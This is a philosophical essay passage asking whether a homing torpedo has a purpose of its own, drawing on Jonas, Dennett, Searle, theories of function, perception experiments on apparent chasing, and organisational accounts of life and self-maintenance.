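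Jonas thought that organisms and torpedoes differ more fundamentally in identity than in memory or adaptability. In his view, an organism remains the same individual only by continually remaking itself through metabolism, whereas a torpedo on a rack stays the same torpedo without doing anything.

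## Whether the purpose belongs to the makers, the users or the observer

A torpedo is for sinking ships even while it sits unused on a rack. It has this purpose because of the engineers who designed it, the navy that bought it and the crew who will fire it. Jonas thought that it had no other purpose, and that the cyberneticians had mistaken a human purpose for the torpedo's own.

### Serving and having

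According to Jonas, cybernetics confuses "serving a purpose" with "having purpose". A hammer serves a carpenter's purpose but has none of its own. Others had made similar distinctions before him. Nahas quotes the American psychologist William James, who held that a mind "not only serves a final purpose, but brings a final purpose". Nahas also reports that the psychologist Warren, writing in 1916, thought self-regulating machines had only the purposes that people gave them. The distinction is clear for a hammer, but Jonas had to show that it also holds for a machine that corrects its own course.

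One of Jonas's examples is the tremor patient from the 1943 paper, who spills his glass of water. Jonas accepted that the patient moves like a machine that overshoots, but thought that the failures differ. The patient wanted to drink, so he misses his own goal. A torpedo that swings from side to side because its hydrophones are over-sensitive, and never reaches the ship, misses our goal. If the navy had wanted an unpredictably moving target for training gunners, the same run would have been a success, whereas nobody else's wishes could make the spilt water a success for the patient.

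A hand or torpedo that swings like that isn't failing just because most don't. If a factory wired nine torpedoes in ten wrongly, the tenth would be unusual but would still be the only one that worked. Nahas draws here on Canguilhem, who held that there is illness because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are. A sick person also tries to cope, perhaps by steadying his elbow on the table. Canguilhem concluded that machines have no pathology. They break down only by the standards of those who rely on them.

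Jonas's other illustration is a commander who orders a pilot to hit a ship. If the pilot simply obeys, the commander can regard him as he would a steering device, and may not care which is on board. A description by inputs and outputs then fits the pilot fairly well, but it leaves out why anyone wants to hit the ship, because that purpose is the commander's. If the commander is himself obeying an admiral, the same question arises about the admiral. Jonas thought this questioning ends only at people's "ultimate concerns; the ends by which we live".

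The commander's case shows that a thing can serve a purpose without having it, but not that a thing which serves a purpose has none of its own. The obedient pilot is an instrument, but he also wants to get home, and he may hate the order. Skinner's pigeons served a weapons project while pecking for grain. So the torpedo may or may not have a purpose of its own, even though it serves the navy's. Jonas could say that we already know pilots want things, and that anyone who claims the same for a torpedo owes us a reason. That is a fair point about who has to supply the argument, but it doesn't show that the torpedo has no purpose.

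### Makers, users and what their purposes rest on

A torpedo's extrinsic purpose can change even if the torpedo itself doesn't. Suppose British sailors capture a German T5 and fire it at a U-boat. Its circuit works as before, but it now serves the British. If a museum displays it instead, its purpose is to show visitors what such weapons looked like.

Nahas argues that neither the makers nor the users settle a thing's function alone, because to state a function one has to say for whom it is a function and to what end. For the people who designed it, a flat-headed screwdriver is for driving screws, but for someone levering up a lid with it, it is for opening paint. People usually ask the designer because the designer usually knows best what the thing is good at. The officer Mayr mentioned, who picks the target, is therefore one user among several, and his purpose doesn't cancel the designer's.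 Users still can't give a thing just any function, since a screwdriver made of chalk, for example, would not open the paint.

Canguilhem offered a historical explanation of how people came to overlook the makers and users. In a lecture first given in 1947, he said that early machines such as pulleys needed a person to work them directly, so everyone could see that they were extensions of the human body. Once machines had their own store of energy, they could run with nobody touching them, and people could forget whom they worked for. A homing torpedo goes further than a clock because it also steers itself. This history explains how people could make the mistake, if it is one, but a machine that began as an extension of the body might still have gained a purpose of its own.

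Nahas has a more direct argument against the idea that extrinsic purpose is all there is. He says that it depends by definition on something else that is intrinsically purposive. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. A thing has an extrinsic purpose only because of the purpose of someone who makes or uses it.
2. If that person's purpose were extrinsic too, it would depend on a further purpose.
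3. A series of purposes that each depend on another must end in one that does not.
4. So if anything has an extrinsic purpose, something has an intrinsic one.

Similarly, if everyone in a village had only money that a neighbour had lent them, there would have been no money to lend. The conclusion leaves open which thing has the intrinsic purpose, and someone who thinks that there are no purposes at all could accept every step. Nahas concludes that the series ends with living agents, but he needs further arguments for that. The first step is the most open to doubt, if it implies that a purpose can come only from another purpose.

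### Whether human purposes are borrowed too

The American philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett disagreed about this step, but they framed the dispute in terms of *intentionality*, the property of being about something. A belief that there is a ship to the left is about the ship, and a wish to sink it is about its sinking, which may never happen. A purpose in the full sense has intentionality because it is always a purpose to do or achieve something.

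In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compared three remarks about thirst. When a man says that he is thirsty, he reports a real desire. When he says that his lawn is thirsty, he speaks only as if it had a desire. When he says that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty", he is right, but the sentence means this only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called these intrinsic, as-if and derived intentionality. Derived intentionality is real but depends on people, whereas as-if intentionality isn't intentionality at all.

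On Searle's distinctions, the figure 40 on a torpedo's depth setting has derived intentionality, because engineers use it to stand for 40 feet. "The torpedo wants to reach the ship" is an as-if description, like "my lawn is thirsty", and only the people who fire the torpedo really want anything. Searle warned that if as-if cases counted, everything would have a mind, since one can say that water tries to reach the bottom of a hill and cleverly finds the easiest way down. Unlike water, a torpedo uses a signal to control a separate supply of energy, so one could count the torpedo as wanting something without counting water. But that difference concerns how the two things move, and Searle would still ask why it should make one of them want something.

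Searle had already distinguished intrinsic from derived intentionality, and Dennett replied in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) that human intentionality is derived too. He began with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts it into a certain state, and if a worthless metal disc does the same, the machine has made a mistake. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, has the same effect. Accepting that coin would have been an error in the United States, but it is correct in Panama once the owners have chosen the machine for this job. Accepting an American quarter is now the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed. The captured T5 is a similar case, because turning towards a U-boat was a mistake when the Germans fired it but is what the British sailors want it to do.

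So far Searle could agree. Dennett then imagined a person who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century and must sleep in a cold chamber until then. She builds a robot to carry the chamber about, find energy and avoid danger. She can't foresee what it will meet, so she makes it able to form its own plans. By Searle's standard, these plans have only derived intentionality, because the robot exists to serve her. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, held that natural selection shaped human bodies in much the same way, as machines that preserve genes. He argued that if the robot's purposes are derived, ours are too, and concluded that nothing has the original intentionality Searle believed in. On this view, a torpedo's aim is far simpler than a person's, but both are derived.

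The argument's weak point is its comparison of natural selection to the sleeper, who wants to survive. Neither natural selection nor genes want anything, as Dennett knew. Nahas complains that people who call evolution a blind watchmaker treat a figure of speech as an agent with purposes. If selection has no purposes, ours can't have come from its purposes the way the robot's came from the sleeper's.

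Dennett can reply that if human purposes arose from a process that had none, then a purpose need not come from another purpose, so the first step of Nahas's argument needs care. Nahas can accept that as well, because his claim is about what a purpose depends on now, and a thing can originate from something without depending on it afterwards. A child exists because of her parents, but her wish to leave home is her own, and they may not share it. Dennett's robot might become like the child, since a machine that makes its own plans could decide that the cold chamber was too heavy to carry. Being made by someone therefore doesn't prevent a thing from having purposes. This does little to show that a Mark 24 has them, because it can't make plans that its makers could object to. When it does something they don't want, a fault or a decoy is enough to explain it.

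### A torpedo assembled by chance

If a thing's purpose depends on its origin, a torpedo formed by accident should have none. The scrapyard copy that raised a difficulty for Bedau is such a torpedo. Suppose a storm assembled it and it homes perfectly. Two well-known theories base a thing's function on its history, and both have clear implications for this case.

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in "Functions" (1973) that the function of X is to do Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. On this account, a torpedo's hydrophones have the function of picking up sound because engineers fitted them for that reason. The hydrophones in the scrapyard copy pick up sound equally well, but they are there because of the wind, so picking up sound isn't their function, just as holding up spectacles isn't the function of a nose. If a wire came loose and the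 copy stopped homing, that wouldn't be a malfunction.

Ruth Millikan's theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), has the same consequence. A thing's "proper function" is usually what its ancestors did that led to their being copied. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and their owners left offspring. An artefact can also get a function from its maker's intentions. The scrapyard copy has neither ancestors nor a maker. Millikan accepted this kind of result even for people. She held that an exact double of someone, formed by molecules coming together by accident, would have no beliefs or intentions because it would have the wrong history.

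Many people find that very hard to believe about the double, who would talk and eat breakfast like anyone else. It is easier to believe about the torpedo, but perhaps only because few people thought that even an ordinary torpedo had intentions. History does provide a standard of failure, which behaviour alone couldn't. A torpedo with crossed wires steers steadily away from ships, and how it came to exist explains why that is a fault.

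Wright's formula is also too broad. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a leaking hose in a laboratory, whose gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas isn't its function. Boorse proposed instead that a thing performs a function whenever it contributes causally to the goal of some goal-directed system. He accepted that a Bible in a soldier's pocket performs a function if it happens to stop a bullet. Nahas finds this definition too broad. A soldier wears a helmet to stay alive, and without one he would have looked for something else to protect his head. He carries the Bible for other reasons and would have carried it even if nobody had been shooting. His goal therefore explains why he has the helmet but not why he has the Bible, so only the helmet has the function of protecting him.

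The three accounts differ about what it would take for the scrapyard copy to acquire a function.

| What happens to the copy | Wright | Boorse | Nahas |
|---|---|---|---|
| It slides into a harbour and sinks a ship that the navy wanted to sink | No function | Performs a function | An accident |
| A crew grabs it and fires it at a ship, as someone might use a rock for a hammer | Only "functions as" a weapon | Performs a function if it helps to sink the ship | Has a function for the crew |
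| The navy tests it and keeps it because it homes | Has a function | Performs one once it helps the navy | Has a function for the navy |

The copy turns towards the noise in every row, including the one where it has no function, so history can't be what makes a torpedo goal-directed in the neutral sense. History may give the torpedo a function, but that isn't enough for purpose in Jonas's sense, because a function usually serves something else, as with a kidney, which has a function though nobody says it is trying to stay healthy.

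A causal test of agency gives another reason to consider the makers. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently. If a heater cooled the room instead of warming it, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent together, because designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently. By the same reasoning, a simple homing torpedo fails the test. If a fitter reverses the link to its rudder, it steers away from the ship and never corrects the mistake. It passes together with its designers, who would have crossed the wires if they had known about the reversed link. The scrapyard copy has no designers, so it fails however widely one draws the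 boundary. A torpedo that could detect when its corrections were making matters worse, and reverse them, would pass on its own. The result depends on where the ability to adapt lies, which for a simple torpedo is with the people who built it.

### Predicting from a goal

The remaining possibility is that the purpose belongs to the observer. The phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 definition already suggested this, and Dennett developed the idea much further. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will do what its builders designed it to do. One who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given those. This observer says that a torpedo wants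 to reach the noise and believes the noise is to the left, so it will turn left.

A prediction based on a torpedo's purpose needs less information than one based on its wiring, but it gives less detail. In the model of a steering run, suppose a stationary ship lies to the left of two torpedoes. One torpedo halves its error at each step, and the other overshoots each time, but by less and less. Someone who knows only that both are seeking the ship's noise can predict that both will end up pointing at the ship. That prediction requires no measurements from inside the casing and would still hold if the electronics were completely changed. An engineer who works from the wiring has to know the sensitivity of the hydrophones, the gain of the amplifier and the response of the rudder, but he can also predict the route, including which torpedo will overshoot.

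He can also predict failures. If the correction is two and a half times the error, the torpedo's swings grow, and the observer who relies on the goal predicts the wrong outcome. She might say that the torpedo was trying to point at the ship and couldn't, but only after it had failed.

Almost anything can be described as wanting something, so Dennett needed a limit. He considered describing a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and desiring above all to stay there. The description fits, since the lectern does stay put, but anyone could predict that from knowing it is a heavy piece of furniture. The intentional stance is worth using only where it gives a prediction that would otherwise be hard to get. The torpedo meets that standard. A marble in a bowl is closer to the lectern, because saying that it wants to be at the bottom adds nothing to saying that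 it rolls downhill.

This makes purpose sound like a convenience for people who don't know how the torpedo works. An engineer gains less from attributing a goal to it than a bystander does, but it would be odd if the torpedo had a purpose for one of them and not for the other. Dennett answered that the pattern is there regardless of who uses it. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement on earth from physics alone, including exactly how a man's fingers would move as he telephoned his stockbroker to buy shares. But unless they also saw that he could have placed the same order by letter, or by calling from another room, they would miss something true about him. The Martians could likewise trace every electron in a torpedo and miss the fact that a torpedo with different electronics, starting from a different place, would have hit the same ship.

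That is a good defence, but it changes where the purpose is. If a pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it, it belongs to the torpedo's behaviour rather than to the observer, and what Dennett describes is very close to plasticity. The observer contributes the words "wants" and "believes". Searle would say that the whole dispute is about whether those words are true, and that a prediction can be right even when they are false. Dennett thought there was no further fact, beyond the pattern, that could make them false. He attributed many more beliefs and desires to a person than to a thermostat, because one can predict much more with them, but he did not think that people have an extra ingredient. How convincing this is depends on whether one accepts it about oneself, and most thirsty people would say that there is more to their thirst than a predictable pattern of behaviour.

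### Seeing a chase

People usually take the intentional stance without deciding to. In "An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior" (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly as people, who fought, chased one another and hid. Heider and Simmel asked a second group of 36 to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and nearly all of them described the large triangle as some kind of bully. A third group of 44, who saw the film backwards, also mostly saw people but agreed less about the story.

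Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cut-out shapes between frames, so when the large triangle appears to chase the disc, it isn't responding to the disc's position. If someone could have moved the disc during a showing, the triangle would have continued on the same path. The students saw a pursuit even though there was no feedback, and the only purposes involved were those of the two psychologists.

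Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl studied the opposite error in "The psychophysics of chasing" (2009). They filled a screen with moving discs, one of which, the "wolf", really followed another, the "sheep". A computer steered the wolf by the sheep's current position, so the wolf was goal-directed in the neutral sense. The researchers varied how directly it homed. When the permitted deviation was 0 degrees, the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, and they compared it to a heat-seeking missile. When the permitted deviation was 30 degrees, the wolf could head anywhere up to 30 degrees to either side of the sheep, and they also tested wider angles.

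Because the experimenters knew which displays contained a chase, they could check whether the viewers were right. Viewers found the chase easily when the wolf homed directly, and did worse as the permitted deviation grew. Yet a less direct wolf is still an effective one. If it chooses its directions evenly from the permitted range, and the sheep stays still at some distance, its average speed of approach is

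speed of the wolf × sin θ / θ,

where θ is the largest permitted deviation in radians. At 30 degrees the wolf closes in at about 95 per cent of its full speed, at 60 degrees at 83 per cent, and at 90 degrees at 64 per cent. The pursuit fades much more slowly than the appearance of it.

In a second task, the viewer controlled the sheep and had to keep away from a wolf hidden among the other discs. People escaped well from a very direct wolf, because they could see it coming, and from a very indirect one, because it hardly approached. They did worst against a wolf between these extremes, which followed them effectively but didn't appear to. Gao and colleagues called this stalking. They also found that the direction the shapes faced affected whether people noticed a chase, although facing a sheep does not by itself bring a wolf closer to it.

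A simple homing torpedo would move as directly as the most direct of the computer-controlled wolves, so people understandably see it as being after the ship. They would be right that it is following the ship's noise, but their impression is poor evidence even for that, since people can have it when watching a film in which nothing follows anything, and can fail to have it when something does. It is worse evidence that the torpedo wants anything, because the wolf that people identified correctly was only a few lines of computer instructions, yet it looked no less determined than a dog.

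The experiments explain why people would see purpose in a torpedo whether or not it had one, so they remove a reason for believing that it has one. They can't show that the belief is false, because the results would have been the same if Gao's wolf had wanted the sheep. They also don't show that purpose is only ever in the viewer's mind. A person who watches a real dog chase a real cat has the same kind of impression, and most of us think it is correct.

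## Whether having a purpose requires having needs

A dog that never found anything to eat would starve, but a torpedo loses nothing if no ship ever comes within range. Jonas thought this difference explains why a dog's chase, unlike a torpedo's run, can have a purpose of its own. In his view, only a thing with needs can have purposes, and only living things have needs.

### Living things and resting machines

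Jonas started from metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter and energy, rebuilds its parts and gets rid of waste. A dog exists only as long as its metabolism continues, whereas a torpedo exists whether it is running or lying on a rack.

Jonas concluded, in a sentence Nahas quotes, that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal". He also wrote of the organism's "needful freedom". As Sachs explains, an organism is independent of its surroundings yet depends on them. It keeps its own form while matter passes through it, but it has to get that matter from them. Food and danger are therefore important to it.

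The cyberneticians had described animals in terms of perception and movement, linked by feedback. Jonas thought this left out a third element, emotion, by which he meant hunger, fear and whatever else makes an animal care about what it perceives. A hungry lion and a well-fed one may see the same zebra and be equally able to chase it, but the hungry one is more likely to attack.

An engineer could object that machines can also have inner states that affect how they respond to what they detect. A torpedo could measure its battery and ignore distant ships when the charge was low. Jonas would answer that the battery reading is just one more signal, because a low battery isn't bad for the torpedo. His argument therefore depends on the claim that an organism has something at stake, not just an inner state between perceiving and acting.

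Canguilhem and Simondon reached related conclusions. Canguilhem held that no living thing is indifferent to its conditions, and he identified health with an organism's ability to set itself new norms. For example, a man who loses the use of one hand may learn to tie his shoelaces with the other, and this becomes the right way for him to tie them. Simondon objected to treating stability as organisms' goal. He thought it was only a means to their further growth, and he called a system in fully stable equilibrium "a dead system" because it has used up its potential for change.

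### From need to organisation

Later theorists tried to say how a thing's physical processes must be arranged for it to have needs. They drew heavily on the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components carrying out those processes and separates itself from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react.

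Maturana and Varela called living systems purposeless and argued that talk of purpose comes from an observer who sees the system in some wider context. On this view, neither a cell nor a torpedo has a purpose of its own.

Varela changed his mind after he began to read Jonas. In "Life after Kant" (2002), he and Andreas Weber argued that autopoiesis does give an organism an intrinsic purpose. The title refers to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described an organism as a thing in which each part is both a means and an end for the others. Weber and Varela held that a cell that keeps producing itself has a perspective from which some things are good and others bad. Their description of the cell was almost the same as the one from the 1970s, when Varela had drawn the opposite conclusion about purpose.

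According to Sachs, the philosophers Villalobos and Ward objected in 2015 that Varela and his followers had described purposeless processes as if they already contained purposes, instead of explaining how purposes arise from such processes.

Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich tried to supply the missing explanation in "What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?" (2017). They used the idea of a *constraint*, a structure that channels a process without changing while the process lasts. A pipe channels water, and an enzyme channels a chemical reaction. In an organism, constraints maintain one another. For example, the heart pumps blood through the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that keeps the heart muscle alive. A set of constraints has *closure* if each helps to maintain another and depends on another. The organism is still open to its surroundings, because it needs food and air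 from outside.

Some systems, such as living organisms, exist partly because of the effects of their own activity. Mossio and Bich concluded that such a system has an intrinsic goal, which is to maintain the conditions its existence depends on. An artefact has only an extrinsic purpose, because achieving its goal isn't what keeps it in existence. A torpedo has many parts that act as constraints, such as wires that channel current and a rudder that deflects water, but these parts don't repair or renew one another. A factory made them, and the torpedo doesn't preserve them by hitting a ship.

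Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, now considers that account too narrow. A system could satisfy it just by continuing to make its parts in the same way, whereas organisms do different things as circumstances change. He proposes to base purpose on *regulatory control*, a living system's ability to adjust its internal processes and behaviour to maintain itself. For example, some bacteria start making the enzymes for digesting a second sugar when the first runs out.

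Bich's revised account brings back regulation, which had interested the cyberneticians. To have the kind of purpose that organisms have, a system must both maintain itself and regulate its activity. A homing torpedo does not qualify, because it controls its heading but does not maintain itself by doing so. A system that rebuilt its own parts but never adjusted to anything would not qualify either, because it would maintain itself without regulation.

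### Whether purpose depends on inner experience

Sachs agrees with Jonas that the kind of feedback a torpedo uses can't explain why anything matters to an organism. But he thinks Jonas was wrong to infer that no circular process could explain it. A torpedo's feedback loop carries information from the sound to the rudder and back, while the circular process Mossio and Bich describe keeps the organism in existence. Sachs argues that this process accounts for "needful freedom". An organism is free because its closed set of constraints protects it from many outside changes, and needful because it must draw in energy and materials to maintain those constraints.

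If Sachs is right, a biologist can look for purposes by experiment. She could block one process in a cell and see whether this causes decay in the structures that other processes depend on. Sachs leaves open whether a broader philosophy of nature, and not only a scientific research programme, should do without Jonas's appeal to inner experience.

Jonas could reply that "needful" now has a weaker meaning. A chemist can establish that an organism requires food to last, but a fire also requires oxygen, and few people think that oxygen matters to the fire. Jonas got from "it requires this" to "this matters to it" by appealing to what hunger feels like. The organisational account does so by defining a system's goal as its own conditions of existence. This definition usefully gives a clear result for torpedoes and bacteria, but someone who thinks that a purpose has to be felt will still say that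 it leaves out the main thing. Sachs accepts that whether anyone has naturalised purpose depends on what "naturalise" and "purpose" mean.

### Three requirements for an action

Self-maintenance explains why a dog eats, but it explains less well why the dog runs round a fence to reach its food. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) try to connect self-maintenance with this kind of goal-directed behaviour. They argue that an animal maintains its habits as well as its body. A habit strengthens with use, and a large network of interdependent habits gives the animal an identity that it can preserve or lose. Within this network, goals serve further goals. For example, someone may look for a glass in order to have a drink, and have the drink in order to feel at ease at a party.

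Barandiaran and Rama allow that an artefact can be goal-directed, in that it heads for an end that someone else has set. But they say behaviour has a purpose in the full sense only if it meets three requirements, which concern how it starts, how it proceeds and how it ends.

*Initiation* requires the goal to shape the behaviour from the start. A woman who comes across a 50-euro note in the street bends down in order to pick it up, but she was not walking along in order to find it. The German T5 torpedo first ran under gyroscopic control, and the ship's noise shaped its behaviour only in the homing stage. Barandiaran and Rama don't require an action's cause to lie inside the agent, so homing arguably meets this requirement, at least if the goal is to point at the noise.

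*Modulatory execution* is their name for persistence and plasticity, including the ability to find another way if something blocks the path. A homing torpedo is persistent, but a simple one that detects a noisy ship behind a breakwater will steer into the breakwater. A dog that meets a fence may look for a gate. An engineer could give a torpedo a routine for going round obstacles, so this failure is a limit of simple torpedoes, not of machines in general.

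The torpedo does worst on *meaningful termination*, which requires that success or failure affect what the agent does next. After a success, an agent moves on to something else, often something the success has made possible. After a failure, it may adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and turn to another goal that fits its wider aims. Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot that halts when it finishes a task may only have reached the end of its instructions.

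When the Mark 24 torpedo rose above 40 feet, it went back to keeping its set depth, which looks like giving up. However, the change made sense only because the navy wanted to spare surface ships. A torpedo that misses and turns round is not clearly trying again either. Its circuit responds to the noise behind it as it would have if the torpedo had started out facing that way.

Barandiaran and Rama apply their requirements to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in one place several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in a second place while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches the first place again.

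Like a torpedo that follows a decoy, this infant ends up in the wrong place. A torpedo that hits a decoy without exploding shows no sign of having expected a ship, but infants may have expected to find the toy, since one study found that they looked at other people more just after a failed search. Some experimenters also told Barandiaran and Rama that infants occasionally go straight on to the second place after failing, although little published work covers what infants do then.

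The torpedo would fail the third requirement even if it didn't explode. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, so it can't go on to anything else either. But Barandiaran and Rama say that the later stages have to be implied throughout an action, even if they never happen, so we should ask what would have followed. If the bee had survived, it would probably have flown back to its hive. The torpedo would have kept turning towards the noise until its battery ran out, as a practice torpedo with no explosive can show.

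### Tortoises and candle flames

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol that seemed to look after themselves. He called them tortoises because each had a shell. A light sensor made them approach moderate light and turn away from very bright light. Their hutch contained a charger and a bright lamp. A tortoise with a full battery turned away near the lamp. As the battery ran down, the tortoise's circuit became less sensitive, so the lamp stopped repelling it and it could enter the hutch to recharge. Once it had recharged, the lamp repelled it again and it left.

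Grey Walter's robot tortoise, unlike a torpedo, behaves in ways that help to keep it running. Jonas's contrast between organisms and machines still applies, though, because the tortoise needs recharging to keep moving but not to exist. Grey Walter could recharge a tortoise with a flat battery and set it going again, whereas a rabbit that has starved to death cannot be revived with food.

An engineer could remove this difference by fitting a tortoise with a capsule of acid that would burst and destroy the machine if its battery fell below a tenth of its charge. The tortoise would then have to keep recharging to exist. But it would have the same circuit and move in the same way as before, so it would be strange to say that the acid had given it a purpose. A defender of the organisational account can reasonably reply that the tortoise still makes none of its own parts, but the account then relies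 on self-production as well as need.

A candle flame raises the opposite difficulty, because it does help to produce the conditions it depends on. Its heat melts the wax, which travels up the wick and burns. Unlike a torpedo stored on a rack, a flame no longer exists once it stops burning. Jonas's contrast therefore groups the flame with organisms. It also groups the whirlpool with them, though according to Bedau a whirlpool has no interests.

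Sachs distinguishes flames from organisms by how far each controls the conditions it depends on. A flame makes neither its candle nor its wick, while a cell maintains its own membrane and takes in sources of energy. This looks like a difference of degree, since no plant makes the sunlight it uses. Sachs admits in a note that it is not entirely clear why additional constraints would be enough to turn one kind of system into the other. Bich's emphasis on regulation may help, because a flame short of fuel just shrinks, but a hungry animal looks for food.

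| System | Ceases to exist if its activity stops | Makes its own working parts | Adjusts what it does so as to keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo | No | No | No |
| Grey Walter's tortoise | No | No | Yes |
| Tortoise with an acid capsule | Yes | No | Yes |
| Candle flame | Yes | Only its supply of melted wax | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If having a purpose requires a yes in all three columns, the results agree with what most people would say about these five cases. But Jonas's contrast between running and resting supplies only the criterion in the first column, which the flame and the tortoise with acid in it both meet.

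### Purposes that cost a life

In 1944 the Japanese navy began using the Kaiten, a torpedo whose pilot steered it into an enemy ship and did not expect to survive. The pilot in Jonas's thought experiment might make the same choice. If an organism's goal is to go on existing, such an attack would work directly against that goal, yet Jonas uses this pilot as his example of someone who certainly has a purpose.

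Jonas could say that needs make the pilot a subject, and that a subject can then come to care about other things more than staying alive. Barandiaran and Rama's account suggests a similar answer, because a person also has an identity made up of habits and commitments, and may sacrifice his body to protect it. On either answer, a purpose doesn't have to serve survival. The torpedo differs from the pilot because it gives nothing up, but its destruction when it succeeds doesn't show that it has no purpose.

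However, if purposes need not serve survival, it is harder to see why a thing without needs couldn't have one. Suppose a composer's body became indestructible, so that she no longer had to eat or breathe. She would have no biological needs, but she would presumably still want to finish her symphony. Calling that a need would stretch the word to mean little more than a strong desire. Jonas might predict that her wishes would fade once nothing could harm her, but she would have a purpose until they did. Her case suggests that needs could explain how purposes first arose, even if some things that have purposes now have no needs.

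### Ways of life

Nahas accepts much of what Jonas said against cybernetics, but he thinks that self-maintenance gives too narrow a picture of purpose. In his view, the organisational account, which he calls the autonomy theory, concentrates on how a purpose is physically realised and neglects many of the things that people use purposes to explain. He thinks it has problems with action, the functions of artefacts and normativity (the standards by which things go well or badly). A torpedo's rudder, for example, has a function but doesn't help to keep the torpedo in existence, so the theory can't explain its function in the way it explains the heart's.

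Writers more sympathetic to the theory have made related complaints. McGann, in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, notes that his colleagues treat autopoiesis as a foundation for purpose but have no account of goals that covers both biological maintenance and people's social and cultural activities.

The same difficulty arises with other animals. A Pacific salmon returning to its home river stops eating, swims upstream, breeds and soon dies. Self-maintenance explains why it spent years feeding at sea, but not why it then makes a journey that uses up its body.

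Nahas proposes instead that an agent is a system that pursues a particular way of life through many goal-directed activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. A salmon's feeding, migration and breeding all belong to one way of life, so its migration can have a purpose even though it dies after breeding. Needs still matter on this view, because a salmon that starved at sea would never breed.

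Someone might say that a torpedo also has a way of life, in which it waits on a rack, runs towards a noise and explodes. Nahas acknowledges that the ecological account of agency, which he builds on, may not make clear which systems it applies to. He could answer that a torpedo has few activities, and that they fit together only because engineers arranged them to suit the navy. That is true of the Mark 24, which had little to coordinate besides keeping its depth and homing. But this answer leaves open how many activities an agent must have, and how much of the coordination it must do for itself.

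### Machines that could qualify

Jonas contrasted organisms with machines in general, but his reason applies only to machines that exist equally well whether or not they are running. On the organisational account, whether a thing has an intrinsic goal depends on how it works now, not on how it came into existence. A cell that a chemist assembled from bottled ingredients would have an intrinsic goal if it went on to feed itself, renew its membrane and regulate its own reactions, but the torpedo that a storm assembled in a scrapyard would not have one.

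The same reasoning would apply to a metal and plastic device that gathered materials, replaced its own worn parts and changed its activities to suit what it could find. Simondon might disagree, since he held that a technical object begins as somebody's ideas put into material form, and that self-regulating machines remain artificial even if they seem alive. But these claims are mainly about where machines come from, which plays no part in the organisational account.

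On the organisational account, then, the need criterion excludes machines that don't maintain themselves, but a machine that did could meet it. The Mark 24 and the T5 are far from meeting it. Better homing would not change this, because a torpedo with more sensitive hydrophones and a routine for avoiding breakwaters would still do nothing to keep itself in existence. A torpedo that did meet the criterion might be a poor weapon, since hitting a ship would destroy it and it would therefore have a reason to stay away from ships.
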